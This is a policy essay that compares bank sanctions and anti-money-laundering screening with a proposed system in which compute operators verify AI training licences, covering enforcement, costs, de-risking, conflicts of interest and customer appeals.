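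Banks in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China began to delay or refuse Russian payments within weeks, before the Treasury had cut off any of them under the order. Turkish exports to Russia fell by roughly a third in the first quarter of 2024 compared with a year earlier. Chinese exports to Russia fell by about 16 percent in March.

The effect on trade with China didn't last. Chinese exports to Russia were about 4 percent higher in 2024 as a whole than in 2023. Traders found intermediaries and smaller banks that did little business in dollars and so had less to lose. Demand in Russia also changed during this period, so the order may not explain all of the initial fall. Still, the timing and the banks' refusals suggest that the threat worked mainly on banks that needed American accounts.

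### Examiners, charters and reports

American banks answer to government examiners as well as to OFAC. Examiners generally inspect every bank at least once every 12 to 18 months, and some work at the largest banks all year. They can ask to see alerts that a bank cleared and judge those decisions for themselves. OFAC has agreements with several bank regulators and consults them about the quality of a bank's compliance program.

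A bank also can't operate without a charter or licence. US regulators can begin proceedings to revoke the charter of a bank convicted of money laundering, but they are very unlikely to close a large bank, because its ordinary customers would suffer. Limiting a bank's growth is easier. In 2024 the OCC stopped TD Bank's American retail banks from growing beyond the assets they already had, about $434 billion. A similar limit on a compute operator would cap its number of chips without cutting off the hospitals and shops that use the ones it already has.

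Banks send reports of suspicious activity to a financial intelligence unit, a government office that collects and analyses them. The US unit, FinCEN, receives more than four million reports a year. It can combine reports from different banks, so one bank's report may expose another bank that ignored the same customer. FinCEN can also penalise companies that fail to report. *largest settlement in history for sanctions money laundering violations* describes the $3.4 billion penalty and five-year outside monitor it imposed on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, for failures that included not reporting suspicious transactions.

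Employees are another source of information. FinCEN has opened a whistleblower portal, and National Law Review predicts it will reveal misconduct that would otherwise stay hidden. Engineers at a compute operator could be especially useful to an AI authority, because a training run on 50,000 chips takes many people to run.

If OFAC suspects that certain payments involve a blocked person, it can also describe those payments to banks and require them to notify it before processing any that match. An AI authority could use the same method to look for a developer whose unlicensed run it had stopped. It would describe the unfinished model to operators and ask them to hold any job that seemed to continue it.

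| Pressure on banks | Do compute operators face it? |
|---|---|
| Penalties without fault | Yes under ordinary sanctions law, but there is no AI licence to enforce yet |
| Regular visits from examiners | Apparently not for customer checks or training runs |
| A charter that a regulator can withdraw | No comparable licence for renting out computing power in the United States |
| Loss of dollar clearing | Yes, but they may depend more on new chips |
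| A unit that combines reports from many firms | Apparently not, although BIS receives some reports on chip deliveries |

Without examiners or pooled reports, an authority would learn about most violations from customers, employees or the operators themselves. Disclosure credit works only if a company thinks it might get caught, so OFAC's penalty rules would probably have less effect on operators than on banks. Raising the maximum penalty wouldn't help much if operators thought the authority would never find out.

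### Dollars and chips

American banks usually settle cross-border dollar payments, a process called dollar clearing. This is why a French bank and an Indian gas importer both had to answer to American authorities. Claims Journal (2026) quotes a Treasury warning about the "risks and potential costs" for non-US companies that use the American financial system to buy energy from high-risk regions.

The supply of advanced chips could give an AI authority similar power over operators. A few companies design most of the chips, American export law covers many of them wherever they go, and an operator that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying new chips. Sellers may also act before the government does. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed about 17 months before Commerce put the company on the Entity List.

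But a ban on new chips works more slowly than a ban on dollar payments. A bank that loses its New York account can't send ordinary dollar payments through it the next day. An operator that can't buy new chips can still use the ones it has, and with 50,000 of the chips assumed earlier, it could pass 10^25 FLOP about 60 times in the following year. The authority might get faster results by asking suppliers to withhold software updates and replacement parts, though a cluster could run for some time without either.

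The threat of losing a chip supplier would also be much weaker against some of the operators an AI authority would most need to influence than against a small operator in Norway. Chinese operators can buy at least some chips from Chinese companies. Google and Amazon design their own, although they still rely on outside factories to make them.

A very severe threat can be hard to carry out. In 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over money-laundering and sanctions failures, but the Justice Department didn't seek a conviction, partly because officials worried about damage to the financial system. A government would probably be just as reluctant to cut off a cloud company that its own ministries use. The threat of a smaller penalty that it is willing to impose, such as a six-month pause on deliveries for one region, might be more convincing.

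### Operators that train their own models

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI all run large data centers and train their own AI models. Some also supply competitors. Google and Amazon, for example, have invested in Anthropic and rent computing power to it.

If such a company had to check AI licences, it would have several conflicting interests:

- It might accept a weak explanation for its own training run.
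- It might delay a rival's order by questioning a valid licence.
- It might be lenient with a rival that was also a large customer, or in which it owned shares.
- It might use a rival's licence application to learn what that rival was planning.

None of this shows that an operator would cheat. Refusing a licensed rival could cost it $2.4 million a day and lead to a lawsuit. A company that had obtained its own licences would also have good reason to want its rivals to obtain theirs. But outsiders would find it hard to tell an honest delay from a self-serving one, and even an honest operator would have trouble proving that it had treated everyone alike.

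Banks have conflicts of interest too. Their traders and salespeople want deals to go through, and banks make payments for themselves as well as for customers. But when a bank sends its own money to someone at another bank, that bank can also check the payment, whereas a training job that an operator runs in its own data center may never pass through another company.

Large banks commonly divide checking among three groups. The staff who deal with customers make the first checks, a compliance department sets the rules and reviews difficult cases, and internal auditors test whether the other two are doing their jobs. The auditors normally report to a committee of the board, so the managers they criticise can't easily silence them.

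An operator could copy this arrangement, and it would help with ordinary mistakes such as an expired licence or a hold that somebody had switched off. It would help less if the chief executive and the board wanted the company to finish a new model before its rivals. Under OFAC's Framework, auditors answer to senior management, and in a company that depends on its next model, senior management may be the source of the problem. At BNP Paribas, compliance staff gave way even though their positions were supposed to let them object.

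### The case for an outside inspector

An outside auditor wouldn't depend on the operator for promotion, but one that the operator chose and paid might still want to keep its client. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied private auditors who measured pollution at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally hired these auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

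A training run is harder to inspect than a chimney. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. But it suggests that the authority should choose the inspectors, pay them from a common fund that operators pay into, and repeat some inspections with different people.

The inspectors would need access to the operator's chip inventory, job records and power meters. They could start by comparing the computation the operator reported with what its chips and electricity use made possible. They wouldn't usually need the model's weights or training data, which would reduce the risk of a leak. Some inspectors would probably have worked for the companies they inspected, since few other people understand such large clusters. The authority could bar them from inspecting a recent employer and from taking a job with an operator soon after inspecting it.

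For in-house runs, the authority should itself check the licence and tell the operator that the run may start. For a rival's run, the operator could send the authority the licence number and the size of the order, and receive only an approval or refusal. The operator would learn little about the rival's plans and would find it harder to invent a reason for delay. If the operator still wanted to refuse a licensed customer because of its licence, the authority could require a written reason and decide within a day or two.

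The operator would still have to supply accurate figures, and an inspector who visits once a year can't watch every job. The authority could therefore protect engineers who report directly to it, even when they report a problem with their own employer's model.

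## How well does bank screening work, and what does it cost?

Saying that sanctions screening works can mean that filters catch the listed names, that listed parties lose access to banks, or that the sanctions achieve their aim, such as ending a weapons program. That aim depends on much more than banks. A government might still build missiles even if every bank refused a listed general's payments. Similarly, a licensed model could prove dangerous because the authority had misjudged it, even if compute operators turned away every unlicensed developer.

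The useful evidence for compute operators is therefore about whether filters catch listed names and whether sanctioned parties can still make payments. The tests described earlier show that filters miss some listed names, especially when the spelling varies. Payments by sanctioned parties are harder to measure, because nobody has a record of those that got through unnoticed.

### Money that takes another route

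Economists partly get around this by looking at whole countries under sanctions. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and colleagues, 2023) uses regulators' data to study lending by German banks and their foreign affiliates. It finds that between 2002 and 2015, banks in Germany cut their lending to sanctioned countries by about 37 percent, but their affiliates abroad often lent more.

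Some of these affiliates were in countries that had imposed no sanctions, and others were in countries with the same sanctions as Germany but weak institutions and anticrime policies. The study covers all lending to a country, including loans to borrowers on no list, so 37 percent isn't the share of listed parties that lost their bank. But the study does show business moving within banking groups to wherever the rules were weakest. An operator with data centers in several countries could move unlicensed training runs just as easily.

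Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch (2017), in *You're Banned! The Effect of Sanctions on German Cross-Border Financial Flows*, found that direct financial flows between Germany and a sanctioned country fell immediately in both directions. But when the EU had acted without the UN, they found that flows between Germany and the sanctioned country's main trading partners rose, and they interpreted this rise as evasion. This is some evidence that a licensing agreement should have many members.

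North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank shows that a determined listed party can keep using the dollar system. OFAC put the bank on the SDN List in 2013. In an indictment unsealed in May 2020, American prosecutors alleged that people working for it had moved at least $2.5 billion through more than 250 front companies, using correspondent banks in the United States. The government had frozen or seized about $63 million of this, or roughly 2.5 percent. The listing did make access harder, since a bank with normal access wouldn't need 250 front companies.

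Imperfect screening works better against payments than against training runs. If banks stop nine in ten of a listed company's payments, the company loses most of its trade. But a developer needs only one operator to accept it. If it tries five operators, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of refusing it, it has about a 41 percent chance of getting its chips. The authority could lower that figure by warning the other operators after the first refusal.

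### The 0.1 percent estimate

The best-known criticism of banks' checks is about money laundering, not sanctions. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, concluded that the rules had an impact of less than 0.1 percent on criminal finances and cost businesses more than 100 times what the authorities recovered. According to the underlying figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, at a cost of more than $300 billion.

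Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much money criminals launder, so the $3 trillion figure is very uncertain. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) report other estimates of the intercepted share, of up to 1.1 percent. They also object that the share leaves out deterrence, since the rules may discourage some crimes and make others more expensive.

Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a blog post, cites Dutch police records from six investigations between 2003 and 2011. The records suggest that drug traffickers paid 10 to 15 percent to have couriers carry cash to Colombia in suitcases, while a bank transfer would have cost about 0.5 percent. The police happened to catch these six operations, so they may not be typical.

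Nazzari and Reuter reviewed the evidence in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025) and found nothing to show that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. The rules could still have raised the cost of laundering once, decades ago, without raising it further since. They did find that the system helps the police build cases. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72 percent had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

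Fracassi and colleagues tried to measure effects directly by comparing countries before and after FATF reviewed them. Detection of money laundering and enforcement against it rose by 31 percent, but they found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the next four years. They warn that the crime data are poor and that four years may be too short.

A higher cost of evasion would help less with AI licences than it does against drug traffickers. An extra 15 percent on the $144 million order would be $21.6 million, and a developer that badly wanted the model might pay it.

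### What banks spend

The most quoted cost figures come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and data to banks and so benefits if the problem looks large. Egan and Heim cite its survey figures for 2022, which are $274.1 billion worldwide and $40.7 billion in the United States for all financial-crime compliance. Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) cites a LexisNexis figure of $206 billion. The difference isn't good evidence that costs fell, because the surveys may have asked different firms or counted different things.

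Official figures are better but cover few banks. GAO examined 11 American banks and estimated that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act cost each of them between about $14,000 and $21 million in 2018. The cost was about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Checking customers' identities made up 29 percent of the total and reporting made up 28 percent. Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks* reports that customer checks cost $15 per new account on average, ranging from $5 to $44.

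Even GAO's figures don't show the cost of sanctions screening separately, because the Bank Secrecy Act doesn't cover it. Better figures may not come soon. In 2026 FinCEN was preparing a survey of compliance costs outside banking, and Orrick reports that the survey would begin with a trial among money services businesses, such as remittance companies.

Private firms pay almost all the cost. Egan and Heim note that the 2024 federal budget gave FinCEN $229 million, while the LexisNexis figure for American firms' costs was about 178 times as large. A government that doesn't pay for a check has little reason to ask whether it is worth the money, and the same could happen with AI licences.

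There are indirect costs too. Fracassi and colleagues found that a country's foreign trade fell by 3.7 percent in the four years after a FATF review, although foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 percent. Trade fell less when the country's rules became more like its trading partners' rules, so a licensing agreement with one common set of rules might cost its members less.

### Why a bank drops an honest customer

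Banks sometimes close the accounts of a whole class of customers because one of them might cause trouble. This is called de-risking. A bank can do it without suspecting any particular customer, simply by working out what an account is worth:

expected profit = income − cost of checks − (chance of a serious violation × cost of that violation)

Suppose a small remittance company brings a bank $5,000 a year in fees, and the bank spends $3,000 a year checking it. The bank thinks there is a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a serious violation, which would cost $10 million in penalties, lawyers and extra monitoring. The expected cost of violations is therefore $5,000 a year, so the bank expects to lose $3,000 a year on the account.

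Better checks may not be enough for the bank to keep the company as a customer. If the bank spent another $3,000 a year and cut the risk in half, it would expect to lose $3,500. But the bank would keep an equally risky customer that paid $50,000 a year in fees, because it would earn $42,000 from that customer.

If the bank had 1,000 of these small remittance companies as customers, it would expect one serious violation about every two years. Closing all 1,000 accounts would save the bank $3 million a year, but nearly all of them would belong to honest businesses. The $3 million doesn't include what those businesses and their customers would lose.

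### Somalia, charities and correspondent banks

American banks have closed many accounts over money-laundering concerns. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) reports that 40 of 86 banks with money-transfer customers closed at least one of those customers' accounts for this reason between 2014 and 2016. In another survey, GAO estimated that 80 percent (±11 percentage points) of banks near the southwest border had closed accounts for the same reason.

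Remittances to Somalia were especially vulnerable because few banks would handle them. Merchants Bank of California had handled most of the money that Somalis in the United States sent home, but in February 2015 it closed the accounts of the companies that transferred the money. Many families in Somalia depended on this money for food and school fees.

Charities have also had trouble with banks. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, which campaigns for charities on this issue, published a survey of American nonprofits that work abroad. About two-thirds reported banking problems. Only about 6 percent reported account closures. Delayed transfers were much more common, and a two-month delay can ruin a relief project.

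The number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, according to data from the Bank for International Settlements. Levi (2020) notes in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* that countries on FATF's grey list can find it harder and more expensive to get correspondent accounts.

Some bankers and researchers reply that sanctions and money-laundering rules don't explain all of this. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold more capital, and many banks gave up foreign business that earned too little. Some correspondent banks also merged. These changes probably explain many closures, but profit and risk are hard to separate. In the example above, the remittance company lost its account because the account earned the bank too little to cover the risk, so either a higher fee or a lower penalty would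 have saved it. Banks also withdrew more from countries with weak controls on illicit money, which suggests that the risk mattered.

### American policy on account closures

Since 2025 the US government has pressed banks to stop closing accounts or refusing customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. President Trump signed an order against such "politicized or unlawful debanking" on 7 August 2025. Mondaq's *Federal And State Efforts Intensify Focus On 'Debanking'* reports that the order calls for decisions based on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". Florida, Tennessee and Idaho have their own laws on such refusals.

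Bank regulators then dropped "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make a bank look bad. A rule in force since June 2026 bars the OCC and the FDIC, another federal bank regulator, from criticising a bank on this ground, according to Mondaq's *FDIC And OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use Of Reputation Risk* (2026).

In October 2026 the OCC published a review of the nine largest national banks, drawing on nearly 100,000 complaints. It criticised vague policies that had restricted customers in lawful businesses such as coal, firearms and digital assets. National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* (2026) notes that the policies may have hit smaller businesses harder, while exceptions let banks keep lucrative customers. The OCC did not rule that any bank had broken the law.

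This campaign would do little for the remittance company. Its bank closed the account because of an estimate of risk and cost, not politics, and could defend that estimate as objective. The government might help the company more by reducing the cost of the checks. A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 is partly meant to do this.

### What licence checks would cost an operator

The operator in an earlier example had 200,000 customers, of whom 30 placed orders large enough for a frontier training run. If it spent 100 hours of staff time on each of those 30, at $200 an hour, it would pay $20,000 per customer and $600,000 in total. Identifying all 200,000 customers at the banks' average of $15 each would cost $3 million, five times as much. The operator may need to do much of that identification anyway to comply with ordinary sanctions law.

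Egan and Heim also expected the burden to be low, partly because most of the operators concerned are large companies such as Microsoft and Google. The $600,000 covers staff but not monitoring software, power meters or the inspectors' pay, which could easily cost more. Even so, several million dollars a year would be small compared with a single order worth $144 million.

Failing to catch one unlicensed AI run could do far more damage than failing to catch one prohibited payment, so a government might reasonably ask compute operators to spend much more on screening each customer than banks do.

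### Three customers and one mistake

An operator would also compare its profit with the risk. Suppose it makes a 20 percent profit on each order before the $20,000 cost of an investigation, and expects to lose $100 million if it serves an unlicensed developer. The last column shows the highest chance of a mistake at which the order would still be worth taking.

| Customer | Order | Profit before the investigation | Highest chance worth taking |
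|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | 64 chips for 30 days, $92,000 | $18,000 | None |
| Start-up | 4,000 chips for 30 days, $5.8 million | $1.2 million | 1.1% |
| Large developer | 50,000 chips for 60 days, $144 million | $28.8 million | 29% |

The university's order could never cross the threshold by itself. But a nervous operator who investigated it anyway would spend more on the investigation than the order earned, so the operator would do better to refuse the order without asking questions.

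The large developer has the opposite effect on the operator. The operator could think there was a one in four chance that the run was unlicensed and still expect to make money by accepting it. Some of the banks in the OCC's review also seem to have been more flexible with lucrative customers. Such flexibility is more dangerous with AI, because the largest orders can produce the most capable models.

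If the penalty were twice the order's value, the start-up's and the large developer's orders would both be worth taking as long as the chance of a mistake was no more than about 10 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent for the large developer, a mistake would have to cost the operator about $2.9 billion. These calculations also assume that the authority detects every mistake. This strengthens the case for the authority to confirm the licences for the largest orders itself.

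### Who would be turned away?

Start-ups that want slightly less computation than the threshold would be at risk, because they have little history and an operator could suspect them of splitting a larger run. Egan and Heim suggest funding from an unclear source as one warning sign, but a genuine start-up could look much like a front company if it raised money through several investment funds that don't publish their investors' names.

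Other signs on the same list could cause trouble for universities, such as managers who hold positions at research institutions in a "country of concern", or internet traffic from such a country. An ordinary research partnership could produce both. Egan and Heim meant operators to weigh these signs before reporting a customer, but an operator short of time might treat any one of them as a reason to refuse the customer.

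Customers from disfavoured countries might lose access even where the law allows it. An operator that has read about Megaspeed might refuse a London start-up with a Chinese founder, particularly if other customers are waiting for the same chips.

Small operators could lose out as well. A system for checking licences costs an operator about the same whether it has 3 customers or 30, and GAO found that small banks spent a larger share of their budgets on compliance than large banks did. Fracassi and colleagues cite research finding that strict US anti-money-laundering rules shifted lending from smaller banks to larger ones. If the same happened with compute, start-ups would have fewer operators to choose from, and more of them would have to rent from companies that train competing models.

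### Thresholds, reasons and appeals

A clear threshold would help most of these customers. The law could let operators skip asking about a licence for any order below 116,000 chip-days, unless they have specific evidence that the order is part of a larger run. It should also protect an operator that follows this rule from penalties if a customer deceives it. Otherwise the operator would still have a reason to refuse the university.

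Customers can more easily split a run to stay below a clear threshold, and raising the threshold reduces what the authorities learn. GAO reports that doubling the dollar thresholds for banks' reports would have cut cash reports by 65 percent and suspicious activity reports by 21 percent in 2018. Law enforcement agencies generally opposed the change. The lower reporting threshold suggested earlier for catching split runs would preserve some of this information, as long as a report didn't delay the order or count against the customer.

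For a start-up close to the licensing threshold, the authority could issue a written decision that a particular job needs no licence. The start-up could show it to any operator, which would look up the decision's number as it would a licence number. The authority would investigate once, at public expense, and each operator would save $20,000. The decision would have to state the size and purpose of the job, so that the start-up couldn't use it for a different job.

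An operator that refuses a customer should tell them why. Banks have often given no explanation, partly because they aren't allowed to reveal that they have reported a customer for suspicious activity. In September 2026 FinCEN and the bank regulators clarified that this secrecy covers the report, not the facts behind it. National Law Review's *FinCEN Clarifies That Banks May Discuss Fraud and Account Closures* explains that a bank can, for example, tell a customer that it closed their account because of suspected fraud, or ask where money came from. The statement doesn't require banks to give explanations, but Pratt (2026) argues in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators should make them mandatory.

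An AI licensing law could, from the start, require operators to give a reason when they refuse a customer. A start-up would know which document to send if it were told "We couldn't confirm who owns 30 percent of your company", but not if it were told it was "outside our risk appetite". An operator that suspected a disguised training run might have to keep its detection methods secret, but it could still say that the customer's use of the chips didn't match the description they gave.

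The customer should then be able to appeal to the authority and get an answer within days, because a start-up may run out of money before a slow appeal ends. If operators' reports of refusals also gave each customer's type and country, the authority could see whether one operator turned away far more universities or foreign start-ups than the others, and ask it to explain.
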